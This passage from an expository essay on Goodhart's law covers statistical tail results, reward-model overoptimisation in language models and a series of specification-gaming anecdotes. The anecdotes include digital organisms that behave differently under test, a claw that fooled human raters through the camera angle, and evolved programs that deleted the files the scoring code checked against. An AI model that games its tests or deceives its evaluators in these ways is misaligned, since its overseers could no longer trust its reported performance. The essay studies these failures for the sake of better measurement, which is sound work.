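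When G and the overstatement both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If G's tail is heavier, extreme scores mostly come from extremely good candidates, and the correlation within the top share approaches 1. If the overstatement's tail is heavier, the correlation eventually becomes negative as selection tightens, but the selection may have to be very strict. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, with a very accurate measure, the correlation becomes negative only when the designer keeps about one candidate in four million.

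They also couldn't prove what happens when the overstatement is log-normal, but their calculations suggested that the expected value might rise, fall and then rise again. Any second rise can't last, because Gui and colleagues prove that for a bounded G and an independent log-normal error, the winner's expected value eventually returns to the average.

Some tails heavier than the exponential are less dangerous than others. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N selection avoids the most severe failures when scores have "sub-Weibull" tails, a class that includes some tails heavier than the exponential but no power laws. The winning score then grows no faster than a power of log N. This limits how fast M can diverge from G, but it doesn't guarantee that G rises.

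El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem drops the assumption that the overstatement is independent of G. They construct a case in which the overstatement averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, yet stronger selection drives the expected value towards minus infinity. This happens because the overstatement's tail gets heavier as G gets worse, so the highest scores come from the worst candidates.

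Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study dependence further in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They define the outcomes by what happens to G as well as by the correlation.

| Outcome | As the threshold on M rises | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M and G stay positively correlated, and expected G approaches its maximum | G heavy-tailed, overstatement light-tailed, the two independent |
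| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but expected G still approaches its maximum | Both normal, independent or not |
| Weak | Expected G stays below some level short of its maximum | G light-tailed, overstatement heavy-tailed, the two independent |
| Strong | Expected G falls to its minimum | G light-tailed, overstatement heavy-tailed and largest when G is low |

"Strong" therefore means different things in the two papers. An evenly spread G with an independent power-law overstatement is strong Goodhart by the 2024 definition, because the correlation becomes negative, but only weak by the 2025 definition, because the expected value returns to the average rather than falling to the minimum.

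For the benign case, Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that G and the discrepancy are jointly normal and that G varies more than the discrepancy. Selecting on M then raises G without limit, whatever the covariance between G and the discrepancy. More generally, if G and M are jointly normal, a candidate's expected G is a linear function of its M. A positive correlation among ordinary candidates would then show that expected G keeps rising with M among the top candidates, but only because joint normality makes the same linear relationship hold at the top of the distribution as in the middle.

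In their strong case, G has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and large overstatements go with low values of G. At any given high threshold, a lighter tail on the overstatement makes the expected value lower. But designers usually keep a fixed share of the candidates, and if that share is small enough, the tail makes almost no difference. Nearly all the survivors were then selected because of a large overstatement, and their average value is roughly equal to the share kept. Changing the tail in this example only stretches or compresses the overstatements, which hardly affects which candidates score highest when the share is that small.

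### Tails in real scores

Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are. Two papers from October 2026 provide some evidence on best-of-N selection, mainly from problems where an answer is correct (G = 1) or incorrect (G = 0).

Gui and colleagues start from an identity that needs no assumption about tails. Let u be a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average G of candidates at that rank. The expected value of the best of N is then

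∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

This is a weighted average of Q, and as N grows, nearly all the weight moves to the top ranks. Adding candidates can therefore lower the expected value only if Q decreases somewhere, and the expected value starts to fall once N is large enough to shift the weight into that range.

Their simulations with up to 512 candidates mostly matched the tail theorems' predictions. Normal errors independent of G never produced a decline, and the heaviest-tailed errors produced one at every level of correlation. For one error distribution with only slightly heavier tails than the normal, the winner must in theory eventually return to the average, but the results kept improving up to 512 candidates.

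They also show that normally distributed errors can do harm if worse candidates have more variable errors. At extreme scores, a difference in spread matters more than a difference in average, so the winners eventually come from the candidates with the most variable errors. If those candidates are worse than average, selection does worse than a random choice. Something similar could happen in phototaxis if robots that drive erratically had more variable scores than robots that park at the lamp. Among thousands of controllers, the top score might then go to an erratic one that got lucky.

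Gui and colleagues tested real scores by combining 13 reward models with five tasks, using 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average. In one of the six, correctness rose when the system chose between two answers, then fell by about 6 percentage points as the number of answers grew to 32. In three others, correctness fell from the start, by 8 to 17 points.

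One of their results supports the ordinary check. They tried to predict in which combinations the system would do better by choosing from fewer answers. Average correctness at the top ranks predicted this with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy at ranking answers overall scored 0.97, and the difference could be luck. A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well is evidently less likely to fail at the top, though this isn't guaranteed.

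The spread of the top scores, used without knowing which answers were correct, reached only 0.36. A long tail of high scores may belong to good answers or to bad ones, which is a reason for caution about methods that use scores alone. One such method is *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), which estimates the shape of the tail separately for each question, though Gui and colleagues lacked the data to compare with it directly.

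Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had a larger variance. If both sets of scores are normal, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

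n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

If the averages are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. A modest mistake in estimating the spread can therefore make the prediction useless.

These results suggest that real scores often violate the independence assumption used in most of the tail theorems. A designer who has ruled out heavy tails still has to check whether the measure is more erratic for bad candidates than for good ones.

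In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the theorems. They argue that a real discrepancy is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, so strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They didn't measure whether strong Goodhart is the default, and six bad combinations out of 65 don't support that claim, at least for up to 32 answers. Their claim about the breaking point is harder to dismiss, because Gui and colleagues themselves prove that results from a finite pool of candidates can't rule out a decline in larger pools.

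### Proxies that can never mislead

The tail theorems concern averages, but a designer might want a guarantee that covers every comparison. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true value. It is hackable if M ranks one candidate above another and G ranks them the opposite way. Their candidates are policies, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation.

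Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the score counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The same score becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected score of 0.5 and an expected value of 0.5. It outscores a robot that always cleans only the kitchen, which scores 0 but is worth 1.

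Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, M is unhackable over all policies only if it ranks them exactly as G does or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Expected M and expected G are both weighted sums of how often the robot takes each action in each situation. If the two sets of weights rank policies differently, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and the set of all policies allows every such change. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because that set still allows small changes in every direction.

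Restricting the candidates to a finite set helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a set always has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't just copy G's ranking. For instance, the proxy might treat two candidates as equal when G slightly prefers one of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition. The condition fails if, for example, the set contains only two policies and a half-and-half mixture of them. Any proxy that is linear in the same way must then score the mixture halfway between the two policies, so it either copies G's ranking, reverses it or is constant.

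A finite set guarantees that such a proxy exists, but the designer still has to find it. To check a particular M in this way, they would need to know how G ranks the candidates, which would leave little need for M. The check is easiest when the set is very small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its proxy is not hackable on a set of two policies, the one the proxy rates best and a reference policy. A generation of 80 controllers is also a finite set, but mutation keeps adding controllers that no earlier check covered.

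Simulators raise a similar problem, which matters because many researchers evolve robots in simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. Even with a finite set of policies, there may be no unexploitable simulator that differs from reality in an interesting way.

Unhackability is a much stronger requirement than most designers need. In the normal example above, M misorders one in four pairs of candidates, yet the highest-scoring candidate of 100 is still worth 1.8. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. The definition also counts pairs that hardly matter. For example, a robot that solved climate change would have a high value and a low score for washing dishes, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely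 to stumble on that behaviour.

### What a sample can show

All of these results treat G as a number, and most depend on the scale. If a designer replaces every M with its square root, the same robots win, but the discrepancies change and a heavy tail may become a light one. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem for M by using only its ranks, but they still average G. If an observer can only tell which of two trials was better, the designer has nothing to average but can still count how often the top scorer beats a randomly chosen robot.

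Designers seldom know the tails either, and they can't estimate them reliably from a small sample if extreme cases are rare. But scoring a robot by camera usually takes much less effort than having someone watch and rate it, so designers can score many robots and ask for ratings of the top scorers, which selection will favor. Suppose they score 5,000 controllers from the example where one in a thousand has a fault. About five will be faulty, and those will have the highest scores. An observer who rates the top 50 will see all of them, while one who rates 50 at random has only about a 5% chance of seeing any.

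This method will probably miss a fault that affects one controller in 100,000, but how much that matters depends on how many candidates the designer will choose from. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of candidates changes the expected value of the best of N by at most Nδ times the range of G. If the designer picks the best of 100, a fault that rare lowers the expected value by at most 0.1% of the range.

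These estimates apply only to the population the sample came from. In best-of-N selection, every answer comes from the same language model, so the ratings stay relevant as N grows. An evolving population changes with each generation, so the designer has to keep rating new top scorers.

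## Choosing how hard to select

Anyone who evolves light-seeking robots has to decide how many of each generation to keep. Rohde and Di Paolo kept the best 10 of 30. Keeping only the top scorer may not work best over hundreds of generations, even if the errors in the scores are well behaved and the top scorer is therefore the best bet in a single round of selection.

### The fittest and the luckiest

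*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated selection with a simple model. Each individual has a genotype, a single number g that stands for its inherited quality. Its child has genotype g + X, where X is a random mutation, and visible value g + X + Y, where Y is luck that the child does not pass on. Of N individuals, the K with the highest visible values reproduce, and each has N/K children. In our notation, G = g + X, M = g + X + Y and ξ = −Y.

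The parameter γ = log K / log N sets the strength of selection, and a lower γ means stronger selection. With N = 100,000, selection keeps about 316 parents at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.2.

X and Y both have Laplace distributions, which are symmetric around zero with exponential tails. The parameter μ is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. If k is 1/μ rounded down, then in a very large population the average genotype rises each generation by v log N, where

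v = 1 − γ if γ > γ_c

v = 2γ / [k(2 − (k + 1)μ)] if γ < γ_c

γ_c = [k/(k + 1)] × [1 − μ/(2 − kμ)].

Suppose luck varies three times as much as mutation, so μ = 1/3 and k = 3. The critical value γ_c is then 1/2, and the second formula reduces to v = γ. The table's last two columns are in units of log N.

| Parents kept of 100,000 | γ | Children per parent | Best child's lead over the best parent | Speed v |
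|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 316 | 0.5 | 316 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

By these formulas, a breeder who keeps only the top 10 progresses no faster than one who keeps 10,000, and both are much slower than one who keeps 316.

When γ is above the critical value, selection almost always keeps the child with the best genotype, a regime Talyigás and colleagues call selection of the fittest. The population advances as far as its best child does. Stronger selection speeds up this advance because each parent has more children, so the best of them is better.

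Below the critical value, selection almost always loses the child with the best genotype and selects the luckiest instead. The threshold is so high that no child passes it without an exceptional Y, and there are so few children near the top that probably none of them has one. If the average mutation has size 1, children that are 3 units worse than the best are about 20 times as numerous as those near the top, and each is about 37% as likely to pass. About seven of them survive for every survivor near the top. At γ = 0.2, the best child is far better than at γ = 0.5, but it rarely becomes a parent.

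Talyigás and colleagues describe this as Goodhart's law in evolution. It is a mild form of the law, because selecting harder slows the rise in the average genotype but doesn't reverse it, even in the regime where luck matters most.

Selection strength also affects genetic diversity, which they measure by how many generations back two random individuals last shared an ancestor. In the luckiest regime this is about 1/μ generations, or 3 in our example, however large the population. In the fittest regime it grows with log N, and their approximation gives about 7 generations for γ = 0.8 and N = 100,000. They derived the approximation from a similar, exactly solvable model, and it agrees reasonably well with their simulations. If a designer finds out late that the measure was wrong, a population with such recent common ancestors offers few alternatives to select from.

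If the population starts in the luckiest regime and γ stays fixed, reducing the noise at first makes the population less diverse. Once the noise is low enough for the fittest regime, reducing it further makes the population more diverse again.

### Why repetition matters

In a single generation of this model, a stricter threshold never lowers the survivors' expected genotype. The harm comes in later generations, because selection also determines the variation they start with.

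Suppose that the effects of mutation and luck are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and that each generation has 100,000 children. If only the top scorer breeds, its children differ only by one generation's mutations. The next winner scores about 13.9 above its parent's genotype, but only a tenth of this is inherited, so the gain is about 1.4. If the top 30 breed, the differences between them carry over and add to the new mutations. By a rough calculation, the average genotype then rises by more than 3 per generation, even though in each generation the top scorer's expected genotype is better than the average among the top 30.

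The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that luck varies more than mutation. If μ is above 1, γ_c is zero and the strongest selection is best. γ_c is 1/3 at μ = 1/2 and about 0.82 at μ = 1/10. A designer who can't reduce the noise should therefore keep more parents, while one who averages several trials of each robot can keep fewer.

The formulas also describe the limit of an infinitely large population, and real populations approach it very slowly. Simulations with 100,000 individuals show the same two regimes, but the formula is unsuitable for choosing how many of 30 robots to keep. Simulations give a similar picture with normal distributions instead of Laplace ones, but with two parents per child they do so only when the noise is moderate. If μ is below 1/2, the population makes no progress on the log N scale. Talyigás and colleagues suggest testing the theory on bacteria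 by making them swim through a tube with a nutrient gradient and varying the fraction allowed to reproduce.

Finally, the model assumes that each child's luck is drawn afresh, independently of its genotype. This fits a robot that happened to start its trial beside the lamp, but not robot B, which scored well by circling the lamp, because B's descendants inherit the circling. If errors are heritable, selection can accumulate them, and harder selection may then reduce value instead of only slowing its growth.

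### Why training on a proxy first helps and then harms

Errors also accumulate in reinforcement learning, where a program gradually changes its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy can raise the true value at first and lower it later.

A household robot has three hours to work. Tidying a room takes it one hour and cleaning a room takes two, and it can do part of a room. The owner wants clean rooms, so G is the number of rooms cleaned, but the score M counts cleaned and tidied rooms equally. The robot starts by doing nothing. Training changes its behaviour in whichever direction raises M most for a given amount of change, which at first means cleaning and tidying more rooms in equal numbers. When the robot cleans one room and tidies another, the three hours are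 full, with M = 2 and G = 1. M can now rise only if the robot cleans less, because cleaning half a room takes as long as tidying a whole one. Training therefore continues until the robot tidies three rooms and cleans none, with M = 3 and G = 0.

The general argument uses the same weighted sums of action frequencies as the proof about unhackable proxies. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the weights for M and for G each define a direction in it. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90°, training on M from a point inside the solid also raises G. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and G may fall in the new direction. Training may then reach more faces, and at each turn M rises more slowly for the same amount of change. A slower rise in M leaves more room for G to fall, so the risk grows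 as training continues.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. They varied the strength of optimisation by changing how strongly they encouraged the program to keep acting at random. In 19.3% of their 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation got stronger. They made the proxies by blending the true reward with a second, randomly drawn one in different proportions, so the figure doesn't measure how often proxies written by people fail. But the results show that a decline can happen without an elaborate environment or a program able to look for loopholes.

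They also derive a rule for stopping early. The designer first sets θ, the largest angle they think possible between the directions of M and G. Training stops when M's rise per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. The household robot's angle is 45°, and sin 45° is about 0.71. M rises at its maximum rate until the three hours are full, then at 0.32 of that rate, so the rule stops training with one room cleaned and one tidied. The robot could have cleaned one and a half rooms, but the rule prevents the fall to zero.

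If the designer had been confident that the angle was at most 15°, they would have set the threshold at 0.26 and continued training until no room was clean. Too much caution can also lose value. If the owner had valued tidying as much as cleaning, stopping at 45° would have given a value of 2 when 3 was possible.

In the experiments, early stopping prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly when avoiding a decline is essential. It also requires knowing how often each action is taken, which is hard to estimate in a large environment.

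### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements of the rise and fall come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, whose ratings were too expensive. They treated its "gold" score as the true value and used its preferences to train smaller reward models as proxies. Then they optimised a language model against the proxies, by best-of-N selection or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

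They measured the strength of optimisation by KL divergence, which indicates how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-N selection it is log N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows slowly with the number of answers. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold scores roughly followed

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

α describes the initial improvement and β the later loss, and their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

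Independent normal errors never make the expected true value fall, so they can't explain these declines. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies and more training data made the declines smaller. A penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N selection to reach a similar result, so a safe divergence limit for one method can't simply be reused for the other.

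Later work found similar declines in other training setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a decline when a language model scored answers against a written list of criteria. They trained a model on medical questions and, every 20 steps, graded its answers to a separate set of questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

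Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They don't treat the stronger judge as ground truth, because its errors might change as the answers change. The trained model's answers also became more like templates, which strengthens their case.

The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true value can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports what looks like a decline from the start in a model for legal reasoning. The model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose. The sample is small, but a designer who first checked at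 step 100 would probably have missed the best version.

How hard to select seems to depend largely on whether the proxy is accurate for the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares several patterns of error mathematically and finds that a proxy can misjudge most answers and still perform almost optimally under fairly strong optimisation, provided it ranks the best 10% correctly. If the errors are among the best answers, results look acceptable under weak optimisation but collapse when it gets stronger.

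Designers would like to set a safe strength before they start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the number of preference comparisons, C, used to train the proxy. If B is the divergence allowed, they prove for a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(B, log C).

Once B exceeds about log C, further optimisation relies on the proxy more than its data can support. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log C, which raises the possible gain by about 41%. For best-of-N selection, B is close to log N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would support choosing among at most about ten times as many answers.

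Their experiments used a large reward model to supply up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted the results well. For the smallest proxies, however, a gain proportional to log C fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested the rule with human preferences or with a model trained on the proxy. The rule also leaves out a constant that depends on how well comparisons from one question carry over to others, so it is better for adjusting a limit that already works than for choosing the first one.

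### Finding the peak

The more reliable approach is to vary the strength of selection and track an estimate of G that isn't used for selection. The estimate could come from the observer's ratings, a more expensive judge, or a test that measures the result directly.

The designer should choose what share of a population to keep by running each candidate share for many generations and comparing the progress in estimated G. A comparison after one generation would favour selecting too hard, as the two regimes illustrate. A single run is enough to choose how long to train if the designer saves copies along the way. The first check should come before training begins, with frequent checks soon after.

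If G is still rising but more slowly than under weaker selection, keeping more parents should help. If G is falling because the population has learned an exploit, weaker selection may only slow the fall, and the designer should go back to the saved copy with the highest estimated G. They could also update the measure and continue. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

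Choosing the copy with the highest estimate is also selection on a score. Suppose the designer checks 30 equally good copies, and each check has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best-looking copy will appear about 6 points better than it is. A fresh set of ratings for that copy gives a fairer estimate. If the designer keeps adjusting the training to improve the independent estimate, that estimate gradually becomes another proxy.

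All this can take a lot of time or money. Testing one generation of the earlier population of 80 robots took 39 minutes. At that rate, a run of 100 generations would take under three days, but trying five selection strengths with three runs each would take about 41 days. Yang and colleagues could afford their stronger judge only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Stopping at the measured peak may also miss a later recovery.

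Sometimes there is no independent estimate. A second camera above the arena would make the same mistake about a circling robot as the first, and two reward models trained on the same comparisons may share their errors. Even the observer's ratings can fail. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Anyone rating it from the same view would have thought its performance was improving and found no peak at which to stop.

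The designer then has to set the selection strength without seeing where the intended value peaks. They can use the stopping rule with a cautious guess at θ, or start from a divergence limit that worked for a similar measure and adjust it for the amount of data. Neither method can show that the guess was wrong. If a mistake would have serious consequences, it is safer to select weakly and accept a lower score, at least until someone finds a way to check the intended value directly.

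## Recognising that selection has met the measure and missed the value

A designer who compares the score with an independent estimate of G can see when the two diverge. Researchers have found many exploits less methodically, by noticing a score that was too good, or watching a simulated creature fall over, and then working out what had happened.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published 32 first-hand accounts of evolution surprising the people who ran it, many of them about exploits. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. We can't use it to estimate how often selection misses the intended value, because an exploit that makes a good story was more likely to get in than a robot that always stops a little short of the lamp. Lehman (2019), in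 *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out a bias in the other direction. Researchers usually patch an exploit before they run the experiment they publish, so they often don't report it. The accounts are more useful for learning where measures break and how people find out.

### Faults in the simulator

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets how hard the brakes press on the drums. Feldt wanted the aircraft to stop quickly and smoothly, and the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Evolution produced controllers that applied a force too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress.

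Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator.

Karl Sims ran into a subtler fault in the early 1990s, when he evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to swim, but some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. His simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This worked well for typical movements, but errors could accumulate in fast ones.

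A weight bouncing on a spring shows why speed matters. If the weight oscillates at ω radians per second and each step lasts h seconds, Euler's method multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step. With ωh = 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps, too little to notice. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, its energy grows to 2.7 times the original over the same number of steps. A simulator can therefore pass every test with ordinary strokes and still add energy to a creature that twitches rapidly. This is extremal Goodhart, because selection moved the creatures out of the range in which the simulator was accurate.

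The simulator can also be a neural network that has learned to imitate a real system. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, including one from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In 2018 they trained a controller to play the video game Doom entirely inside a network that predicted what the game would do next. In some early runs, the controller's movements kept the monsters from firing and made fireballs that had started to form go out. Those movements don't have that effect in the real game, so running the controller there exposes the problem. This check is easy for a video game but harder for an aircraft.

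### Faults in the scoring code

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and it scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty number-sorting program. They wanted the program to return its numbers in order, and the tests checked whether anything in the output was out of order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

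In another experiment with GenProg, the score compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers read their code and found that they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing. The other candidates then got full marks too, so selection could no longer distinguish between them. If the researchers had examined only one of the candidates with perfect scores, they might have picked one that had not touched the files and found no explanation for its score.

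The fault can also be in the way an instrument samples the world. Dharna and colleagues describe in detail how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that oscillates steadily at 25 kilohertz. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, the parts that normally regulate such a circuit. The score rewarded a circuit for producing any signal, matching the target frequency and keeping it steady, all measured over a 2-millisecond sample, or about 50 cycles. One circuit came close to a perfect score.

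When Bird and Layzell connected an oscilloscope, they saw that the circuit's frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver rather than an oscillator, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals were stable enough for the circuit to score well over the sample of 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles. A longer sample might have given it a low score, but the researchers would first have had to suspect that 50 cycles weren't enough.

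### Conditions nobody stated

Some exploits need no fault in the simulator or the code. Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which took them further.

Suppose a creature is a uniform pole 10 metres tall and its foot stays in place. When it topples, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, an average of 0.5 metres per second over a 10-second trial. A pole twice as tall averages 1 metre per second, as long as it lands before the trial ends. Selection can keep improving the score by making the pole taller, whereas a creature with rudimentary legs may hardly move. The score correctly measured how far the creatures moved, but Sims hadn't said that they should still be able to move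 afterwards.

Peter Krcah had a similar problem when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but it sometimes produced a motionless tower. He then scored the distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. By this measure, some very tall creatures jumped nearly ten times as high as before. The new score seemed to have worked extremely well until Krcah watched the creatures, which were long poles with a few heavy blocks on top. A pole kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot up through the air without jumping.

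Watching helps only if the observer can recognise that something is wrong. In a lens-design problem, evolution beat earlier solutions by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which anyone would object to. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions, and the results scored very highly on a standard geological criterion. It took an expert to see that they showed chaotic piles of rock that no geologist would accept.

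An observer without specialist knowledge could also have approved of a controller that Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained for a fusion reactor. The controller kept hot plasma stable with magnetic coils, as required. But it used coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to use the controller again.

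Lehman calls this kind of result a negative side effect, because it achieves the goal but harms something else. He reserves "reward hacking" for cases like Krcah's poles, where the goal itself was missed. The difference depends on how narrowly we define the goal. The controller did very well if G is only stable plasma, but if G also includes a machine that lasts, the controller had a high M and a much lower G, like any other exploit.

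### Behaviour that changed under test

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory and compete for processing time. He wanted to know how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

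Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria had intended, and then began to rise. He eventually discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. The system deleted every mutant that was fast under test, which left only mutants that were slow everywhere and mutants that were slow only under test, so this behaviour could evolve without the organisms having any knowledge of the test.

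Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main population's inputs. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Organisms could replicate faster by performing certain computing tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster later. Ofria ended this by tracking replication rates in the main population. He had noticed the problem only because he looked at those rates as well as the test results.

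A test can also have a pattern that makes the intended skill unnecessary. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks scored well although they had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by reversing its last response. A designer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the networks had learned to recognise food. The researchers investigated further because the networks looked too simple for the task.

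### Strange behaviour that delivers the value

An unexpected solution isn't necessarily an exploit. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots with two light sensors to see whether they would find the crossed wiring of Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle. Most of the wirings that worked produced other behaviour. Some robots backed towards the light, and others spun towards it in loops.

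The robots reached the light, although their spinning made them look broken. Spinning still worked at high speeds, where the Braitenberg robot couldn't correct its course quickly enough. It was also less affected by small differences between the robots' hardware, and a spinning robot was less likely to get stuck in a corner. If Watson and Ficici had added a term for facing the light, they would have selected against a better solution.

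In another case, Babak Hodjat's system produced a set of signal-routing rules that seemed too small to be correct. His team expected an error in the fitness calculation, so they tested the rules on every possible input and found that all the answers were right. The rules were short because they relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

Hodjat's team was right to be suspicious, but a strange solution shows only that the designer's expectations were wrong. To call it an exploit, the designer also needs evidence that G is low. That evidence is rarely as complete as Hodjat's, because most problems have too many inputs to test them all.

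### When the observer is the weak point

The robotic hand from the last section is the best-known case in which watching failed. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to train simulated robots from human judgements instead of a formula. A person repeatedly saw two short video clips of the robot's behaviour and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward from these choices, and the robot learned to increase it. In one task, the robot had to grasp an object with a claw.

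All the clips came from a single camera angle. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't touching it. M was the observer's approval of the video, not the grasp. The team dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

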